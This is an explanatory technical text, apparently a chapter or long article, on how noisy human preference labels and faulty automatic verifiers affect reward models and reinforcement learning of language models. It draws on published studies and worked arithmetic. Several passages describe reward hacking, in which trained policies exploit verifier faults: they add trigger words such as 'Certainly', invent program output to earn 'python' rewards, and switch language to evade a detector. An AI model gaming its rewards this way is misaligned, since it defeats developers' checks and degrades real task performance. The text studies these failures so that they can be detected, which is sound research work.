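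If the cycle is uneven, the fitted scores do produce an order. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The scores put A first, C second and B last, even though most annotators prefer C to A and B to C. A single annotator can also produce a cycle, for instance by judging A against B on accuracy, B against C on tone and C against A on length.

A different problem arises when some annotators have stronger preferences than others. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But if everyone chooses the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than B, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

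*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this a case of hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms the rest.

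They prove that, with unlimited data covering all pairs equally, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. This measure comes from a voting rule and here means the average chance that an answer beats the others. In the uneven cycle, A beats the other answers 65% of the time on average, C 50% and B 35%, which explains why the scores rank them in that order.

It also means that the ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons, so A scores higher if the data contains only those two. Once C is included, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 70%, because everyone prefers B to C. B now scores higher, although the annotators' rankings haven't changed.

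Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such choices, however many there are. The result assumes that people always choose the answer they value more. If they choose more erratically when they care less, their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. If each annotator's choices in the 60/40 example followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60% would choose A only 73% of the time, so A would win 44% of all comparisons and B would get the higher score. Few projects could count on their annotators to choose this way.

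Mixing two labelling instructions has the same effect as mixing two groups of people. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

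| Training comparisons | Harmful answer to a jailbreak scores higher | Accuracy on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, although the annotators who were asked about harm would presumably have rejected it. Like the spam filter with the newsletters, the reward model could not determine which rule applied.

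### Similar prompts that need different answers

A reward model can also be inconsistent even when its training labels are consistent. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, paired prompts that have similar wording but different correct answers. In one pair, the first prompt is about the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and the second is about those in additive models (red, green and blue). A reward model passes if it scores the correct answer to a prompt above the answer to the other prompt in the pair.

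Reward models built on the language model LLaMA-7B passed 53.6% of these tests, compared with 50% for guessing. A majority vote of three of the researchers passed 82.8% of a sample. A reward model given training examples in the same format passed 64.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary preference data rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%, so ordinary test accuracy would have shown little of the difference.

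The researchers then trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with the improved one, and had people rate answers to 500 questions. The usefulness score rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy stayed about the same. The improved reward model was trained on different data, so consistency may not be the only cause of the gain. The models are far weaker than current ones, but a team can still use the test by writing pairs of prompts that differ in one important detail and checking that the scores change when the answers are swapped.

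### How much preference noise does a policy tolerate?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran one of the first controlled tests of preference noise in language models. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct and corrupted them in 5% to 50% of pairs. They then trained a small language model directly on these pairs, without fitting a separate reward model, and measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

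Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the pairs were wrong. Random flips did about as much harm as errors concentrated on pairs of similar quality.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 16% of labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger one. The worked example, in which flipping 20% of labels halved the gap, falls in that range. Accuracy was much less sensitive, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, so a team that monitors only accuracy would probably not notice the flips.

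Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The picks of a model trained with half its labels flipped scored no better than random picks under a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores that the flipped-label model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence that the policy is improving.

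When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the closest pairs did far more damage than flipping the clearest ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a wider range of patterns of flipped labels on simulated robots. A program compared pairs of movements by their true reward, and they flipped 10% to 40% of its choices. They flipped some at random, and others because the movements looked alike, involved unusually large forces, or received similar scores from the reward model.

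At a 10% error rate, errors with a pattern led to a lower final reward than random ones in 83% of comparisons. The most damaging errors were usually hybrids, made on pairs where the reward model was uncertain and the movements were also similar or hard to judge. But the results varied between robots. When 30% of choices were reversed, on the pairs where the reward model was least certain, a running robot's total reward was 182, compared with 473 when the reversals were random. A walking robot did better with the patterned errors, with a total reward of 498 compared with 363 for random ones. Each total is an average of five runs, and the runs differed widely.

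Li and colleagues mainly used RIME, a method for detecting and correcting wrong preferences. RIME assumes that the reward model will assign wrong preferences a low probability, which works for random flips but less well when the errors have a pattern. In most of their tests, at least one of three methods without such correction did better than RIME.

Errors on close pairs can also be harmless. A 7-billion-parameter vision-language model chose the wrong image in 45.8% of comparisons for the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, but the system trained on its choices still learned to do it. With random errors at the same rate, training failed. Most of the model's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. Wu, by contrast, reversed all the closest pairs, which gave the reward model a consistent false pattern to learn. An annotator who guesses on close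 pairs probably does much less harm than one who gets them wrong for the same reason each time.

### Repeating and swapping comparisons

Having people repeat comparisons gives an estimate of how often they choose against their own preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If people have a stable preference but choose against it at random at rate e, their two choices agree (1 − e)² + e² of the time. A rate of 20% gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which matches the observed agreement.

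Agreement was 73.9% when people had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". By the same formula, the flip rates are about 15% and 29%. The sample is small, so the overall agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 79%. Collecting 400 repeats would narrow the margin to about five points either way, and would add 4% to the cost of labelling in a project with 10,000 comparisons.

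Showing answers in random order takes no extra effort. Suppose annotators choose the first answer without thinking in 20% of comparisons. If the order is random, half of those choices are right and the other half are wrong, which has the same effect as randomly flipping 10% of the labels. If one model's answers always come first, the same habit raises that model's scores.

Random order doesn't reveal who has the habit, though. To find out, a team has to show some pairs again in the opposite order, ideally to the same person after a delay. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), language model judges compared every pair in both orders, while human annotators saw each pair in random order. Reversing every pair doubles the number of comparisons, so reversing a sample is usually enough for human annotators.

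Wu found that asking annotators to explain their choices can fail badly as a check. After 50 people had chosen between answers, the experimenter sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, even though it contained factual errors. A reasonable explanation is therefore poor evidence that a recorded choice is correct, and repeating the comparison is a better check.

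### High agreement after filtering

Published agreement figures are hard to compare because projects measure different things. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a κ of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs, but this κ gives small differences in preference strength less weight than large ones, and the researchers calculated it after removing much of the disagreement.

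Three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-point scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those differed by more than two points. If there were only two options, at least three of any five annotators would agree, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even if everyone chose at random. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but the 0.89 agreement was measured after filtering, and a new annotator might agree with the remaining ratings less often.

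Teams can improve their instructions to raise agreement without discarding data. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts judged whether each answer was correct and then which answer was better. After the team revised the instructions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

Careful judgement takes time. The 29 professional annotators in *Cheems* (2025) each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Two people judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement, and they used the guidelines rather than their personal views to discuss differences. At that pace, having two people judge 10,000 comparisons would take 500 person-days. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid crowdworkers one cent per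 comparison, which leaves little time to check facts.

### Asking how much better, and in what respect

Strength ratings address part of the 60/40 problem, because an annotator can say that B is much better. But they don't show that one person's "much better" is worth ten times another's "slightly better". Wang and colleagues found that ratings from one vendor clustered around a clear preference for one answer or the other, while those from another clustered around no preference. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, but their prompts also differed. A team should compare the distribution of ratings between annotators before using strength as a weight.

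Asking annotators separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness, tone and length can expose disagreements that a single choice hides. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Repeating a question to the same annotators won't reveal this difference if each one sticks to one reading. Separate ratings also let a developer change the balance between criteria later without collecting new labels. However, annotators have to answer more questions per pair, and someone still has to choose the balance.

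A reward model can learn something irrelevant when the criterion is left unstated. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led reward models to rely on features such as text format. Recording which preference applied to each pair made these conflicts avoidable. In HH-RLHF, for example, this would mean telling the reward model whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harm.

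### Dropping, weighting or modelling disagreement

The simplest response to contested pairs is to drop them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only clear preferences, which left 291 of its 821 usable judgements. Gao and colleagues improved their results by keeping only pairs on which their correct judge had a confidence of at least 80%, though this discarded more than half of the data. This filter helped when labelling errors fell mainly on close pairs, but not when labels were flipped at random, because clear pairs were then just as likely to be wrong. A real project has no correct judge, so its filter would be less accurate.

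Another option is to flag pairs in which an independent reward model scores the rejected answer higher, as *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) did with several public datasets. As with other flagged labels, someone should read each pair before changing the label. A manual check can also reveal errors that annotators didn't cause. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that went unnoticed for months. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

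Removing inconsistent annotators can shift the overall ratings as well as reduce noise. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed people who had rated the harm of similar prompts inconsistently, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed ratings must have leaned in one direction, so a team should check whose views it would lose before filtering this way.

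A team can instead give contested pairs less weight by training on the share of votes, as in the earlier experiments with photographs. If three out of five annotators prefer A, the fitted gap in reward is only 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on such shares and has the reward model predict a spread as well as a score. Training on shares requires several annotators per pair, and with five, a fixed budget covers a fifth as many pairs as it would with one.

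A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer can show that annotators followed different rules, even if nobody recorded which rule each one followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. They then ranked answers by the low end of the range, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly dislike. In one version, the harmful answer scored higher in 32.1% of jailbreaks before this change and 13.4% after it, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

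If a project knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can fit a separate reward model for each group. This helps when the disagreement is legitimate, as it may be between students who need a grant and students who don't. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even a method that accounts for diversity can discard acceptable alternatives if it ends up choosing one target for everyone. But separate models need enough data from each group, and the developer has to decide which one to use when a user's group is unknown. They also don't let the developer compare how strong two groups' preferences are, since the groups' scores have no common scale.

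### A taste that everyone shares

Suppose every annotator likes long answers, and an extra 100 words adds 0.5 to an answer's score regardless of what the words contain. An answer that would lose nine times out of ten on its content starts 2.20 behind, and 440 words of padding close the gap. Annotators will agree with each other about the padded answer, and they will make the same choice three days later or with the order reversed. Groups that share the taste will have similar reward models. Dropping contested pairs won't help, because pairs decided by a shared taste are not contested. The same is true of flattery if everyone prefers an answer that praises the user's essay.

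Training the policy on the scores makes this problem worse than it looks in the data. The long answers that people compare include both good and bad ones, but the policy can make every answer longer.

Annotators share only some of their preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes earlier findings that annotators tend to prefer longer answers overall, but found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. Agreement checks will detect those disagreements but miss the shared preference for length. A reward model can also learn to prefer longer answers when no annotator does. In Wu's experiments, flipping half the labels left no real preference to learn, yet the correlation between length and score rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels.

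High agreement between language models is no more reassuring. The models in *TaP* agreed with each other on over 90% of pairs, more often than people did, but models may share tastes that users don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges were much more likely than users to choose answers that used the users' stored memories.

To find a taste that annotators share, a team has to change the suspected feature and keep everything else the same. It can take 200 good answers, add sentences that repeat what is already there, and have annotators compare each padded answer with the original. If the padding makes no difference, each version should win about half the time, and the padded version would rarely win more than 57% of the comparisons by chance. The team can test for flattery the same way by opening each answer with a compliment. It can also run these tests on a reward model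 with little effort by comparing the scores the model gives the two versions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends evaluations that control for length. If the reward model prefers padded answers to the originals, it is better to state in the guidelines that repetition is a fault, relabel a sample of the affected pairs, and add training pairs in which the original beats its padded copy. A flat penalty on length is riskier because some questions need long answers.

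## Checking automatic graders that assign rewards

When a program can check an answer, that program (the verifier) can assign the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The developer then doesn't have to learn the reward from people's preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Fatigue doesn't affect a verifier, but the verifier can still accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative).

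### Comparing answers to the same question

The usual training methods are group-relative. The policy writes several answers to one question, the verifier scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, all three accepted answers have an advantage of 1.29. Training then reinforces the right answers less than it would have, and reinforces the accepted wrong answer just as much as the right ones.

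If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This happens on every question when a verifier accepts everything or rejects everything.

### How well a verifier separates right from wrong

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is a statistic known as Youden's index, or J:

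J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If a verifier randomly flips a fraction e of its rewards, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink the gap between two spam filters. Checking the verdicts on 200 right and 200 wrong answers is enough to estimate a J of 0.7 to within about 0.07.

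Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give error rates for several verifiers of mathematical answers:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, tested on artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

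The judge and the reward model have a similar J but err in opposite directions. Rule-based checkers of final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones, although Gupta and Joshi found exceptions to both patterns.

### What J predicts when errors are random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what group-relative training should do when the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a question, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, p falls at a rate proportional to

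(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

If J is positive, however small, p shrinks towards zero, so errors slow training but don't change the final result. If J is zero, training doesn't push p up or down. If J is negative, p grows until nearly every answer is wrong.

The paper estimates that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5 as with a perfect verifier. The formula gives the same result if half of the policy's answers are correct and the verifier makes both kinds of error equally often. When 90% of the answers are correct, progress is about three times slower than with a perfect verifier, and the gap keeps growing. If there are no false negatives, p eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but if there are, it falls only as 1/t. Near the end of training, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth multiplies the total number of steps by about three without false negatives and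 by about ten with them.

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupting the verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
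| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the model predicted. But the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores were still far apart, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as clean training.

At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula may explain why. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, if the verifier accepts every right answer and 70% of the wrong ones, only 18% of the answers it accepts are right. If it rejects 70% of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, every answer it accepts is right. The average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers, J/σ, is 0.68 with the false positives and 1.55 with the false negatives. These two figures swap on a problem that the policy solves 87%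 of the time. So random false positives should do more damage on hard problems, and random false negatives on easy ones.

The prediction that errors only slow training also assumes that nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Many projects add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as in training on human preferences. The policy then settles where the push from the rewards balances the penalty. A lower J weakens that push, so the policy settles with more wrong answers, and longer training doesn't reduce them.

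### Errors that the policy can learn to use

Real verifiers often err because of a feature of the answer, such as its format, and a policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared these systematic errors with random ones. The researchers used decimal arithmetic questions, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the right answer. They trained on a deliberately faulty verifier while tracking the true reward, which is what a fully correct grader would give.

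The two main models were Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. At each of up to 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The researchers tried these errors separately:

- **Random errors.** The verifier rejects 20% or 50% of right answers, or accepts 20% or 50% of wrong ones.
- **Format.** It rejects right answers that contain a common marker for displayed formulas, or right answers that lack it.
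- **Language.** It rejects right answers written in English.
- **Near misses.** It accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct number, or within 100%.
- **Trigger words.** It accepts any answer that contains a particular word.

The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new questions, with these results:

| Error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
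| Half of right answers rejected at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Half of wrong answers accepted at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Right answers with the formula marker rejected | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Answers within 10% accepted | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Answers with "Certainly" accepted | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Answers with "python" accepted | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although random errors also lowered OLMo's final score. A policy can avoid a systematic false negative by changing the feature that causes it. For example, one grader rejected every correct answer in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, but this only delayed learning, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its English.

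Accepting near misses or the word "Certainly" caused the true reward to plateau well below its level in clean training. With near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four answers to a question then usually got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and they provided no training signal.

With "python", the true reward collapsed. The policy wrote something that looked like a program and then an invented output, instead of a normal solution, and the verifier rewarded it every time. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of a solution that was usually right.

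### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word was so much worse than the other, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* introduces the conditional advantage of a trigger. This is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, calculated from the true reward. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If three answers contain the trigger and two of these are right, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If only one of the three is right, it is −0.33.

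The researchers measured this for three-word phrases in OLMo's answers before training, then trained a separate model with each of about 60 phrases as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
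| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to accompany right answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare. A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rare phrase that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared, because the policy learned to answer correctly before it learned to use the phrase.

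### Why the initial error rate doesn't predict the outcome

Suppose a trigger that makes the verifier accept wrong answers appears in 5% of them before training, and the verifier makes no other errors. J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, starts at 0.95, which looks excellent. If the policy learns to use the trigger every time, the false-positive rate rises to 1 and J falls to 0. Measuring J before training therefore doesn't show how accurate the verifier will be on the answers the policy learns to produce.

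A lower initial error rate can even go with a worse outcome. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But the final results were worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the policy learned from the one-sided rule to overestimate or underestimate.

Whether a faulty verifier harms training also depends on the policy. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did not harm it. Approving a verifier because it worked with one model is therefore risky.

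A verifier's error can do much less damage when it occurs less consistently. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct verifier. Training was much slower when the verifier accepted these answers 80% of the time, and it collapsed completely when the verifier accepted them every time. Perfectly consistent false rules also did the most damage in Krestnikov's small language models.

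These results come from hand-made errors in a simple task. They held across three repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but real verifiers can have several faults that interact. In Everitt and colleagues' theory, a few false rewards could mislead an agent completely.

### The dispute over noisy data

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The model wrote answers in groups of 16. The researchers chose some groups at random and reversed every test result for all 16 answers.

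Late in training, the average test score was 89.0 out of 100 with no errors. It fell by less than one point when the researchers reversed up to 20% of groups and by 2.0 points at 30%. Above 30%, scores fell sharply. The evidence for a safe level is weak because the test used only 90 problems, and the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The verifier always penalised answers without a properly marked code block, so part of what the model learned may have been formatting.

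Reversing a whole group is also a mild error. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if two answers out of eight are right, they each get −1.73 instead of 1.73. If this happens 20% of the time, their average advantage is 0.6 × 1.73, or 1.04, which is still positive. Reversing results one at a time scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, reversing all the results for individual answers gave 0.864, and reversing single test results gave 0.854. Clean training gave 0.900. Most of these comparisons rest on only two runs.

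Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers instead of wrong verdicts. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong references did almost as well as one trained on correct ones. Those references were supposed to be a model's own mistakes on maths problems, but when Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original check had failed to recognise an equivalent form. Using language models and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references because they were correct.

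A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong references, scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and no share was clearly safe.

They also tested real mistakes in BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections to a random sample of 600 pairs, and another checked them. They found errors in 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original pairs than when trained on the corrected ones.

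Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers by pointing out that they studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards in one pass through the data probably had correct rewards in the next. But a wrong reference answer stays wrong in every pass and always favours the same answer. Gupta and Joshi therefore expect random errors mostly to slow learning, and errors tied to particular questions to reduce accuracy gradually.

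Even random errors can do lasting harm in some set-ups. In one study that the survey describes, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no errors, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Another study penalised movement away from the starting model and left out a common limit on the size of updates. In that study, scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

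Some models also improve with rewards that carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a standard maths test with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the test in earlier training; when given the first 60% of the text of each problem, it could complete more than half of them. A team can compare its results with a run on random rewards before crediting its verifier with an improvement.

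### Can a policy exploit wrong reference answers?

The survey classifies Zhu and Kang's wrong references as errors that a policy can't exploit. This seems to conflict with their finding that the model's average reward during training was 149% higher on wrong references than on clean data. They interpret the higher reward as the model exploiting its own flawed habits. The same model had produced the wrong references, so it could earn rewards by repeating the mistakes it already tended to make.

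A grader with a wrong reference answer rewards fewer wrong answers if the policy rarely makes the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe this effect in training where the policy's most common answer serves as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of the references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the policy's wrong answers seldom matched the wrong references.

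The survey's classification makes sense if exploiting an error means finding one trick that works everywhere, like adding "Certainly". Learning to answer 14 because one problem's reference is wrong doesn't help the model with the next problem, so this kind of exploitation can't spread as easily. This may be why accuracy on new questions fell gradually instead of collapsing. The high average reward doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit the errors, since it could have matched many of the references from the first step. Stronger evidence would be an increase in those matches during training.

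Still, "unexploitable" seems too strong. If every reference is wrong, right answers are never rewarded and some wrong ones are, so J is negative on the training questions. A policy can exploit these errors one question at a time by repeating or memorising the rewarded mistake. J would then predict collapse on those questions, but it is little help in predicting what happens on new questions, where the policy has no wrong reference to match.

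### Equivalent answers with different rewards

The expressions 1/e² − 1/6 and (6 − e²)/(6e²) are equal, but Plesner and colleagues point out that a text-matching verifier will reject one if the reference uses the other. Better checkers convert both to a standard form, but their results depend heavily on their settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of the same software disagreed on 49.9% of them.

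Automatic checkers often reject correct answers. One study examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, most of which differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. Checkers can also be too lenient. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was at least 10,000, which would happen if it allowed an error of one part in 10,000.

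A team can check for both faults before training by writing several equivalent forms and several near misses for each kind of answer, then confirming that the verifier accepts all of the equivalents and none of the near misses. For a reference of 12,000, the equivalents might include "12000", "12,000" and "1.2 × 10⁴", and the near misses 11,999 and 12,001. The test has to take the required format into account, or a strict verifier may appear wrong when it is correctly enforcing the instructions.

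### Judges that contradict themselves

Language models can grade answers that a fixed rule can't, but they introduce new inconsistencies. Plesner and colleagues note that earlier studies found these graders sensitive to the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. Suppose a grader compares the same answers from two models on 100 questions, once in each order. It prefers model A's answer 70 times when that answer comes first and 50 times when it comes second. The grader must have changed its verdict on at least 20 questions.

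Shuffling the answers turns a judge's preference for the first position into mostly random error, as it does with human annotators. Order can't affect a judge that scores one answer at a time, but rewording the instructions can still change its scores.

A team can test a judge's consistency by rewording the request, or by asking once whether an answer is correct and once whether it contains an error. A judge that replies yes to both questions has contradicted itself. Repeating the same request is less informative and may not reveal a contradiction. Plesner and colleagues, for example, ran their judges with a setting that removes most of the randomness, so an identical request would normally get an identical verdict, right or wrong. Two consistent replies can still both be wrong, so a team also needs some answers with known correct verdicts.

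Adding judges helps less when they tend to be wrong on the same cases. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority verdict would be right 98% of the time. But according to a study in the survey, nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes because they made many of the same mistakes.

A judge's accuracy can also vary with the answers it grades. In another study, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. An average over all problems would hide these differences and mislead a project that trains mostly on hard ones.

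Plesner and colleagues compared two judges that predicted whether code would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model being trained reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when a program ran the tests instead. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct answers, so that figure alone wouldn't have shown the difference between them. Each comparison is a single run, and the judges graded different answers, so it isn't clear which of their faults mattered.

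When a policy exploits its judge, the training reward typically rises while the true reward falls. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that accepted outputs containing no real answer, and policies that found such outputs by trial and error and then produced little else. In one experiment, this happened in five of ten runs. Larger judges weren't reliably safer. A person reading a random sample of highly rewarded outputs would quickly notice an extreme case, but it could take an expert to spot a persuasive wrong answer.

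### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows how often its verifier errs, it can adjust the training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. Their backward correction replaces each reward with one that is right on average. The arithmetic is easy to follow with the earlier error rates of 0.1 and 0.2. Subtract the false-positive rate from the reward and divide by J:

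(reward − 0.1) / 0.7.

An accepted answer then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

Dividing by a small J makes the rewards very erratic. At a J of 0.1, the rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer differ by 10. The correction also has to come after the group calculation, which would otherwise cancel it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

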